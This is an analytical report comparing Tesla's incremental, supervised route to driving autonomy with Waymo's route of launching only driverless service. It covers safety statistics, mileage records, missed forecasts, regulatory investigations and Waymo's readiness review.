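# Incremental deployment versus leapfrogging to full autonomy

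## The two routes and how to compare them

An autonomous system does a job that a person used to do moment by moment, such as driving a car, flying an aircraft or editing a company's software. Early versions make mistakes, so somebody has to supervise them at first, and the developer has to choose when to start selling. The incremental route is to sell early, with the buyer as supervisor, and to remove the supervision as the system improves. The leapfrog route is to sell nothing until the system can work without a human fallback. A few companies follow a hybrid route, selling supervised systems to consumers while also running or supplying driverless fleets built on related technology.

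Cars are the best-known case. Tesla took the incremental route, while Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, took the leapfrog route.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

*SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a chart from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the six levels (0 to 5) that most of the industry uses. At Level 2, or driver assistance, a car might keep itself in the middle of a motorway lane and match its speed to the car in front, but the driver still has to watch the road and to steer or brake when the system gets something wrong. At Level 4, or driverless operation, a passenger could hail a local taxi and sit in the back. The taxi needs no human driver within its operating domain, meaning the places, roads and weather its makers designed it for, and it must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. *Levels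 of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

At Level 3, which lies between them, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. Level 5 would be Level 4 without the limits on place and weather.

The levels describe the role that the design gives to the person, regardless of what the person does. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the full standard behind the chart, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver but is neglecting the job. The levels also imply no particular order of market introduction, according to the SAE committee that wrote them, so a company can build a Level 4 taxi without first selling a Level 2 car.

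"Leapfrog" is slightly misleading, though. *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, called the two strategies "something everywhere" and "everything somewhere" and described both as incremental. Carmakers gradually automate more of the driving on every road. Newcomers skip the supervised product and start with a vehicle that does all the driving in one small area, then enlarge the area. The report expected carmakers to keep selling and leasing cars, at first mainly to wealthy consumers and fleet operators. It expected driverless fleets to sell rides and deliveries, perhaps to people who cannot drive or cannot afford a car.

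### The case for small steps

Selling early brings in data. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) wrote that Tesla was learning from just over 3 million miles of its fleet's driving a day, and that he expected worldwide regulatory approval of true self-driving to take about 6 billion miles. Driving that far would take about five and a half years at a constant pace, and less as Tesla sold more cars. According to Andrew Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Tesla's engineers looked for situations that the system handled badly, collected similar scenes from customers' cars, retrained the neural network on them and sent the new version back to the fleet. By 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles from cars equipped with Autopilot, its driver-assistance product, while Waymo had about 10 million.

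Incremental deployment also brings in revenue, because customers pay for the cars that gather the data. The equipment can be cheap. By Miller's figures, Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car in 2019, when the sensors and computing on a Waymo vehicle might have cost more than $100,000.

Public familiarity also matters, though it is harder to measure and can turn into distrust. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research institute RAND, suggested that cars that reach the road early might match the average human driver sooner and so save more lives overall, but that a crash by a car that was not ready could cause a backlash strong enough to stop the whole industry. Musk also argued that it would be morally wrong to hold back a system already safer than an unaided driver.

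### Urmson's case against them

The best-known reply came from Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, in his 2015 TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road*. He compared the conventional wisdom, that driver assistance would gradually improve until it became self-driving, to saying "if I work really hard at jumping, one day I'll be able to fly". Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), a monthly bulletin from its Google years, referred readers to the talk for the team's reasons for building a fully self-driving vehicle.

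Urmson's main evidence was a 2013 trial in which Google lent its cars to 100 employees who did not work on the project, for use in their daily lives. They had two hours of training and had to pay attention, because the car could still fail. All of them loved it. A Porsche driver who called the idea "completely stupid" on the first day ended by saying that everyone should have one, which supports the point about familiarity. But the team also looked at what people were doing inside the cars. One man, at 65 miles per hour on a freeway, turned round to get a laptop and then a cable out of his bag to charge his phone. Urmson concluded that drivers will become less reliable as the technology gets better.

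The mechanism is plausible because a supervisor has less reason to watch a system that errs once a month than one that errs every few minutes. The trial is weak evidence for it, since Urmson told one story and didn't say how many of the 100 employees let their attention lapse. Still, the employees had been briefed and knew the car was experimental, and it would be surprising if paying customers were more careful.

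He also compared how many decisions each kind of system has to get right. American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, and a driver-assistance system has to act correctly on those occasions. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, and has to get them all right. The ratio is 100,000 × 1,000, or eight orders of magnitude, which Urmson likened to the gap between his running speed and the speed of light. The argument is weaker than it sounds because it fits emergency braking, which acts only in a crisis, but not a Level 2 system, which steers continuously and so makes decisions at much the same rate as a driverless one. Decisions a tenth of a second apart are also hardly separate tests of the system. The remaining difference is that a person may catch a Level 2 system's errors.

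Urmson also said that a driver-assistance system cannot brake merely because a pedestrian might step into the road, since drivers will not accept a car that brakes for no visible reason. A self-driving car, he said, can slow down, get a better view and then decide.

Chris Anderson, the host, asked whether Tesla's approach, in which a driver would one day feel safe enough to climb into the back, was a dead end. Urmson agreed that it was, but conceded that driver assistance could "save a lot of lives in the interim". He had told the audience about Steve, a blind man whose journey to work took two hours instead of thirty minutes. Driver assistance, however good, does not help people who cannot supervise it, and this part of the argument holds without evidence from a trial.

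On the radio programme 99% Invisible, Urmson said that a steering wheel creates an expectation that the person behind it will do something. Nadine Sarter, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, also worried about inattentive drivers, but she disagreed with him on the programme and wanted to keep a driver in the vehicle who could intervene.

### Who supervises

Leapfrog developers also use human supervisors for years. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock noted that developers almost always tested on public roads with trained operators behind the wheel, ready to take control. Some states, including California, required this.

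Such an operator is a safety driver, a trained employee who supervises a test vehicle for the developer or a contractor. A customer who supervises a product may do the same task, but is using the car to get somewhere. The developer can select safety drivers, train them, limit their shifts and dismiss them. After an intervention, its engineers can reconstruct what the car would have done if left alone. The developer has far less control over customers, though there are many more of them and they pay. Customers who buy a Level 2 car also take on a duty to supervise it, which those who buy a driverless ride do not have.

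A company can change who supervises its system when it changes products. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving needs constant supervision from the car's owner. When Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, it gave that job to safety monitors in the passenger seats.

An SAE level follows from a vehicle's design, so a Level 4 vehicle is still Level 4 with a safety driver on board. Any comparison therefore has to count supervised miles, driven with a person ready to take over, separately from driverless miles, driven with nobody in that role.

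### The yardsticks

Six measures serve to compare the routes. For aircraft, warehouse robots and AI agents, flights, hours or tasks take the place of miles.

| Yardstick | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Years to driverless service | Time from the start of a programme to the first public service with no human driver or supervisor on board |
| Driverless miles | Distance driven with nobody ready to take over |
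| Money spent | Everything the developer paid out, whether customers or investors supplied it |
| Harm per mile | Crashes, injuries or deaths divided by distance |
| Total harm | Harm per mile multiplied by the miles driven |
| Harm prevented | The harm human drivers would have done over the same distance, minus the harm that occurred |

Public data on driverless mileage are incomplete. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of crash rates, could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other operators publish few or no mileage figures and no national rule requires them to. Waymo reports 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Miles count as driverless when remote staff only advise a vehicle that keeps driving itself (remote assistance), but not when they steer or brake it (remote driving). The federal crash database has one category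 for both.

Harm per mile is hard to interpret for a different reason. In a supervised car, it measures the system and the human supervisor together, so a low rate may be due in large part to the supervisor.

The last three yardsticks can also give opposite rankings. Suppose human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A supervised product with half that rate, driven for 10 billion miles, is involved in about 55 deaths. An experimental fleet with twice the human rate, driven for 100 million miles, is involved in about two. The fleet has done far less total harm, but it has added about one death compared with human drivers over the same distance, while the product has prevented about 55. Harm prevented is the yardstick that matters most to the public and the hardest to establish, since nobody can observe the crashes that did not happen. By this measure, delay is also harmful. RAND's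 *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that waiting for nearly flawless cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths.

### How many miles show that a system is safe

Road deaths are rare per mile driven, so a short record with no deaths is little evidence of safety. A simple calculation shows how many miles without a death would be meaningful evidence.

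Let *p* be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a developer needs a clean record so long that a system with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

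Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. The rule works for anything countable. If an AI agent finishes 300 comparable tasks without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its serious-error rate is below about 1%.

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

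The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a system is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles. The human benchmark also varies. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and it covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so a taxi that stays on city streets should be compared with the death rate on those streets. When the software changes, miles driven by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

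This is a problem for both routes. Tesla's customers, at the 2016 rate of 3 million miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in about three months, but with a person ready to catch the errors, so the record would provide little evidence about the system alone. A leapfrog developer needs driverless miles, and it cannot collect hundreds of millions of them before it starts driverless service. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety in advance, and that developers would need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, though some uncertainty would remain even then. Less severe events require fewer miles. Again assuming a clean record, showing that a system matches the human rate takes 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

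## Tesla: selling supervised driving on the way to autonomy

Tesla has sold driver assistance since 2015, and for most of that time it has told buyers that the same cars would one day drive themselves. By December 2026 it was running taxis in Texas and Florida with no driver or monitor aboard, but private owners still had to watch the road.

### What Tesla sold and what it asked of drivers

Tesla released Autopilot to Model S owners in October 2015 as a software update. On motorways it kept the car in its lane, held a distance from the car ahead and changed lanes when the driver signalled. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A year later the company began selling a more expensive option, "Full Self-Driving Capability", before it had finished the software. According to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping*, Tesla sold the option until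 early 2024 without using the word "supervised".

Buyers waited four years for a version that could handle city streets, including turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights. Tesla released Full Self-Driving Beta to a small group of customers in October 2020, and by the end of 2022 anyone in North America who had paid for the option could use it. In the release notes, Tesla warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and asked drivers to pay extra attention.

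In March 2024, with version 12.3.3, Tesla renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD for short. The version 12 series also replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a neural network that learns from video. The driver still had to supervise the car. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, attaches a footnote to the product's name: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous."

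It is hard to say how often the driver has to step in, because the best public figures come from volunteers. Fortune (2025) described a tracker to which owners upload the problems they log while driving. For the version that customers had in mid-2025, it showed a critical intervention about every 340 miles. At 30 miles a day, that is one roughly every eleven days, which is seldom enough for attention to wander, as Urmson feared, but far too often for the car to drive unsupervised. The Next Web puts the average distance between interventions at only about 25 miles, which is consistent with the tracker's figure if most of them are minor. The longest drive without an intervention that The Next Web could confirm was a coast-to-coast trip of 2,833 miles.

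### How customers' driving trains the software

Tesla's data loop starts with customers' cars, which run the current software on ordinary journeys. By late April 2026 they were driving about 29 million miles a day with it, double the rate at the start of the year, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

Most of that driving is useless for training. A car on an empty motorway records nothing new, and no mobile connection could carry the video from all its cameras. So Tesla's engineers write triggers, small programs that save a few seconds of video around a particular event, such as hard braking or two parts of the software giving different distances to the same object. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a computer-vision conference in 2021 that his team used 221 triggers to gather a million ten-second clips for a single project, which trained the cars'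 software to estimate distance and speed without radar.

An intervention can also act as a trigger. The car records what led up to it, and the driver's steering and braking give an example of what the software should have done. If the volunteers' rate of one critical intervention per 340 miles still held in April 2026, the fleet would have produced about 85,000 of them a day. Interventions are noisy evidence, though, because drivers also take over to be polite or to change their route, and an error the driver doesn't notice doesn't lead to an intervention.

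Next, people and software label the clips, marking lanes, vehicles and other things the network must recognise. Since version 12, the network has also learned from clips of good driving by copying how the human steered and braked. Tesla retrains the network in its Texas data centres, which had more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity by mid-2026. It can run a new version in customers' cars without letting it control them, and compare the software's decisions with the driver's. Tesla then releases the update, and customers begin finding its mistakes.

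In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators repeated what some former labellers of the clips had told Reuters. The labellers had watched Teslas hit a concrete wall, nearly strike children, and fail to avoid a construction zone or pull over for emergency vehicles. One would not ride in a Tesla robotaxi even if paid. Their accounts are good evidence of the kinds of mistake the system makes, but they reveal little about how often it makes them, since triggers are meant to find the worst moments in millions of miles.

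As Tesla's software improves, each mile yields fewer mistakes to learn from, so the fleet has to drive further for the next improvement. Supervision also limits what Tesla can learn from each mistake, because once the driver brakes, Tesla can only simulate whether the car would have recovered by itself.

### Promised dates

In 2014 Musk described being able to fall asleep in a Tesla and wake up at the destination, which he has since called the "acid test" of autonomy. He has given many dates for this and for the robotaxis that would rely on the same software. Most of the recent dates come from earnings calls covered by The Next Web, Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* and the investor feed Longport.

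| When | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | The first robotaxi service opened in June 2025 |
| April 2025 | Customers will be able to sleep in their cars in many US cities by the end of the year | No customer could |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis will cover half the US population by the end of the year | Musk cut the target in October to 8 to 10 metropolitan areas |
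| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin, and service in 8 to 10 areas, by the end of the year | First Austin rides without monitors in January 2026; service in seven areas by July |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest | In October Tesla gave a date of around the second quarter of 2027 |

Musk's wrong forecasts were all too early. If he had merely been uncertain, some would have been too late, so the dates are better evidence of his optimism, or of what he wanted buyers and investors to believe, than of the state of the software. After missing the end of 2025, he also raised his estimate of the mileage needed for safe unsupervised driving from 6 billion to about 10 billion miles.

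The promise itself has become smaller. On the October 2026 earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said he expected the first customers' cars to join Tesla's robotaxi fleet in 2027, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent. The cars would first have to connect to Tesla's fleet-management system and its geofence, a digital boundary they must stay inside. A privately owned Tesla would then be driverless only where Tesla's taxis already operate. This falls short of a car that drives itself on any road, and is close to the "everything somewhere" strategy that the International Transport Forum expected from the newcomers.

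### The Hardware 3 cars

The plan also depended on cars that customers already owned. In October 2025, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet, Musk said that a software update would make millions of Teslas already on the road fully self-driving. On the April 2026 call, he admitted that Hardware 3, the computer in about four million of them, "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". Those cars were about half of all that could run FSD, and some of their owners had paid as much as $15,000 for the option.

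Tesla has released FSD v14 lite for these cars, a version of its newer software made by distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. A driver must still supervise it. Driving without supervision would require new hardware, and The Next Web found no price or schedule for it.

Owners have had trouble getting an answer about free upgrades. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that shareholders voted a question on the subject into fifth place before the October 2026 call. Tesla's head of investor relations skipped it but read out nine others, including some that ranked lower. Nobody else on the call mentioned Hardware 3 either.

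A company that sells a car today and its autonomy later has to guess how much computing power the finished software will need, years before that software exists. Tesla guessed too low with Hardware 3, which it began fitting in 2019, and cars with that hardware will not be able to run the software in full. A company that runs its own taxis can make the same mistake, but it then replaces its own equipment at its own expense. Tesla's equipment belongs to its customers, who bought it partly because they relied on Tesla's guess. The cars have still been useful to Tesla because their supervised miles helped train the software.

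### Taking the supervisor out

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with Model Y cars. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* (2025) reported that the company invited selected customers and put a safety monitor in each car. The service started with 10 to 12 vehicles. According to Hawkins of The Verge, the monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat with access to a kill switch, while those in San Francisco sat behind the wheel.

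Tesla's mileage figures sound different depending on where the supervisor sits. On the company's quarterly call in October 2025, Elluswamy said that the Austin fleet had covered more than 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to a summary by VectorShift. This showed that the cars could get through most trips without a person steering. But a person in another seat was watching and could stop the car, so these miles were supervised, as were the million that the San Francisco Bay Area fleet had driven by then with a person at the wheel.

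Tesla gave its first Austin rides without a monitor in January 2026, but offered very few for months. As of late May, Texas had authorised 42 Tesla vehicles for driverless operation, compared with 577 of Waymo's, and The Next Web reported that Tesla's fleet was shrinking while the company waited for version 15 of its software. On the July call, Tesla said that reliability was the key to expansion and that it expected demand to far exceed supply, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a summary.

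The service then spread quickly. By July Tesla was offering rides without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Its Bay Area cars still had drivers because Tesla ran the service there with FSD (Supervised) under a state passenger-carrier permit. On 3 September it put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin. These two-seat taxis have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and they run the same software as the Model Y taxis. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reported on 2 December that the Cybercab had reached Dallas and would start in Miami on the 10th. A crowd-sourced tracker then counted more than 1,300 vehicles in the whole robotaxi fleet. Kothari also noted that most of the fleet operates in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do, so looser laws partly explain where Tesla offers the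 service.

A Cybercab passenger has no controls to take over, so if the software cannot cope, any human help has to come from outside the car. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's blog post, found five cases in federal crash reports in which remote operators had intervened, and argued that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. Whether they do depends on what the operators did. A Level 4 system should not need a person to brake remotely because the software has failed to, but it could still need someone to drive a stranded car out of a junction after it has stopped safely. Crash reports also leave out trips on which a remote operator took over and nothing went wrong, so five is the minimum number of interventions.

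### How far the driverless cars have driven

In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. At their April rate, Tesla's customers drove that distance in about 19 minutes. The written *Q2 2026 Update* omits the 380,000 figure and instead charts paid robotaxi miles, on a scale that runs to 2.5 million. Its list of robotaxi areas includes the Bay Area, where the cars have drivers, so counting all paid miles as driverless would greatly overestimate the driverless total.

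The record was too short to support Elluswamy's argument that it vindicated Tesla's reliance on cameras, without the radar, laser sensors and detailed maps that other developers use. Even with no reported crashes, a fleet needs to drive about 1.6 million miles to show that it matches the human crash rate, and Tesla itself decided what counted as "notable".

The total has since grown fast. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). According to 苏's summary of Tesla's third-quarter report, the total reached nearly 3.2 million kilometres (just under 2 million miles) by the end of September, an eightfold rise on the previous quarter. That implies about 250,000 miles at the end of June, which could plausibly have grown to 380,000 by the call three weeks later.

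On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted that the company had not said whether this included supervised miles. Judging by earlier figures, most were probably driverless. Tesla's fleet drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week, in mid-October, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). A questioner on the October call put weekly growth at about 15%. If that rate held from the end of September, the driverless total would have reached about 9.5 million by 2 December.

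In October, Musk claimed victory over Waymo because Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, compared with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 there. He wrote that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert noted that the Waymo figure was an average for April to June. Nationwide, Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week that spring, seven times as many as Tesla in its best week. Tesla's growth is still impressive, and at 15% a week it would close a sevenfold gap in about 14 weeks if Waymo's mileage stayed the same. Few fleets sustain that rate for long, since growth eventually requires new cars, depots and cities as well as better software.

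### Regulators and Tesla's replies

NHTSA's biggest action so far concerned driver attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after the agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. The fix was a software update that added warnings and checks, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough.

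California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over its marketing, and in December 2025 an administrative judge ruled that the company had misled consumers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The judge recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to change its wording. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward in the case to complain and that sales would continue. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had stopped using the term Autopilot in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

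The wording is still in dispute. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 owners discovered that Tesla had inserted "supervised" into old purchase agreements and that they could no longer open the originals. Tesla also faces a class action over what it said about FSD between October 2016 and August 2024. A buyer from 2017 has a fair complaint, since supervised driving is a different product from the one Tesla had advertised.

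Federal investigators have meanwhile turned to how FSD drives. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, of 2.88 million cars, over reports that some ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. NHTSA had received 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report from China's state news agency. Tesla did not comment at the time, but it updated the software that week. NHTSA also sends special teams to investigate individual crashes. It has opened nearly 50 such investigations into Teslas with driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

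Outsiders have trouble following these cases. The two senators wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted details from its crash reports as confidential business information, and they asked NHTSA why it allows this.

Two inquiries from the autumn of 2026 concern Tesla's robotaxis. One is an audit that NHTSA opened on the day the Cybercab entered service, set out in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a driver with a wheel and a brake pedal. The audit examines how Tesla certified the Cybercab, and in particular how far it relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car. The agency sent 21 requests and, when Tesla asked for more time, extended the deadline by 30 days to 30 October. By mid-November the Cybercab had been in eight crashes,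 according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Tesla's general position, set out on the July call, is that it will persuade regulators with its vehicles' record and that rules should not prescribe technical solutions in advance.

The other inquiry began with a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists one complaint and three social media reports, with no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. The evidence is slight, but if a robotaxi does speed past a school, Tesla cannot say that a driver should have been watching, as it can with FSD.

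## Waymo: no product until no driver was needed

Waymo has never asked a customer to supervise a car. It began in 2009 and opened its first driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its parent company Alphabet and outside investors funded the eleven years of development. By September 2026 the service had reached 14 cities.

### From test cars to a taxi service

Google dropped its motorway driver-assistance product after the 2013 employee trial that Urmson described. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), written by Waymo's own staff, says that early tests of systems relying on human intervention convinced the company that Level 4 was the best way to make driving safer.

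The first driverless trip on a public road took place in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). Waymo took five more years to offer driverless rides to the public. A car that completes one trip may still fail on one in a hundred, a rate no taxi service could accept.

Waymo spent much of that time in Phoenix, where it began carrying passengers in Chrysler Pacifica minivans in 2017. In an application to run driverless vehicles, it wrote that it had started running cars there without test drivers after driving 5 million miles on public roads and simulating more than a billion miles a year. Most rides still had a safety driver. In early 2020, Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, and 5 to 10% of them, or at most about 200, were driverless.

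By September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those miles, less than 0.4%, were driverless. So in its first decade Waymo, like Tesla, learned mainly from supervised miles, but it used safety drivers instead of customers to supervise.

### Testing before the driver leaves

Waymo buys cars that already meet federal safety standards and specifies backup steering and braking, so that a single broken part does not leave the car out of control. It then adds its own computers and sensors, including cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

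Waymo can test the car on closed courses without endangering the public. It also uses these tests to check its simulator. If engineers want to know whether the software would brake in time in an emergency, the simulated car has to slow down at the same rate as the real one.

Engineers also use simulation to estimate what the car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. Waymo starts from the recording of the drive and simulates the rest of the scene with its software still in control. It models how other road users would have reacted and estimates the severity of any collision. Repeating this over many recordings lets Waymo predict how often the software would crash in a given area and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers there. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a fair degree of uncertainty in this method, because it depends on a model of how other people behave.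 A simulated cyclist who always swerves in time would make the software look safer than it is.

In each new place, people first drive the cars themselves. Next the software drives with a safety driver on board, and Waymo has a programme to manage these drivers' fatigue. When the company judges the software ready, it removes the safety driver, starting with a small area and few trips. Waymo's own employees usually ride first, followed by members of the public who have signed up, and then anyone with the app. The last step can be quick. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo began admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 2 September. Six weeks later, anyone could hail a ride in San Diego or Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

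### The readiness review

Waymo holds a readiness review before it removes safety drivers, adopts new software or makes a major change to its hardware or operating domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the review's twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Which faults or foreseeable misuse could cause harm, and whether engineers have dealt with the risks that are too high |
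| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance | How well the car avoids crashes that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as a model of a sober, attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
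| Impeded progress | How often the car stops wrongly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity risks | Whether testing covers the situations most likely to cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug, and whether staff have resolved it |
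| Risk management | Whether staff are resolving the more serious known risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether Waymo notices and handles new dangers in service |

Each testing method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior managers reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, makes the final decision.

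The board can approve a release with limits. It might exclude dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, assign more of that mileage to the cities Waymo knows best, or try the software on part of the fleet first. Failing one criterion does not automatically block a release, but Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked entire deployments. After a launch, engineers on call day and night can take some or all of the cars off the road.

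All these people work for Waymo, which has a commercial interest in launching. Favarò and colleagues also tell outsiders what Waymo measures but not what scores it requires. State regulators provide some outside control. California's Public Utilities Commission had to approve Waymo's latest expansion in the state, and did so in August 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

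### Growth in miles and cities

Waymo's driverless mileage grew slowly at first, then very fast. The yearly figures below are Waymo's own, as Teoh and colleagues cite them, and the totals come from Waymo's safety page.

| Area | First year listed (million miles) | 2024 (million miles) | Total to June 2026 (million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.074 (2020) | 20.9 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco | 0.070 (2022) | 13.5 | 82.4 (whole Bay Area) |
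| Los Angeles | 0.140 (2023) | 5.03 | 67.1 |

Webb and colleagues give the same 74,000 miles as the total driverless mileage up to September 2020, so the first Phoenix figure may not cover exactly one calendar year.

Waymo passed a million driverless miles across all its cities in January 2023, according to its paper *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. In 2024, only the second year listed for Los Angeles, it drove 5 million in that city alone. Much of what Waymo had learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently carried over to Los Angeles.

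The total passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. It covers only the three areas in the table, plus Austin and Atlanta, so it seems to leave out the cities Waymo opened earlier in 2026. The total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give as the minimum for comparing deaths with those involving human drivers, but Waymo drove nearly all of its miles after opening to the public.

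Mileage also overstates how much transport Waymo provides. In California its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, but the data are not enough to tell. Waymo still gains experience from empty cars, and they can still hit people, but they earn no fares. Demand was also growing, with 1.53 million Waymo rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

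Waymo is also enlarging the areas it already serves. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported in late October that the company was adding this area within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area.

### What still depends on people

When a driverless car meets a situation that its software cannot interpret, such as an unexpected road closure, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the scene and answers or suggests what to do. The software can use or reject the advice.

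Waymo's *Advice, not control* put the number of agents on duty at about 70 worldwide in February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 vehicles and was driving more than 4 million miles a week. Seventy people could not be secretly driving a fleet of that size. The typical one-way delay for agents abroad is also about 250 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 11 feet. That delay could be a serious handicap for steering a moving car remotely, though it hardly matters when an agent is advising a stationary one.

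Waymo's remote assistance agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Only the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes, can move a stopped vehicle. Moving a vehicle is closer to remote driving than to advice, although Waymo says its remote assistance staff do not steer or drive the cars.

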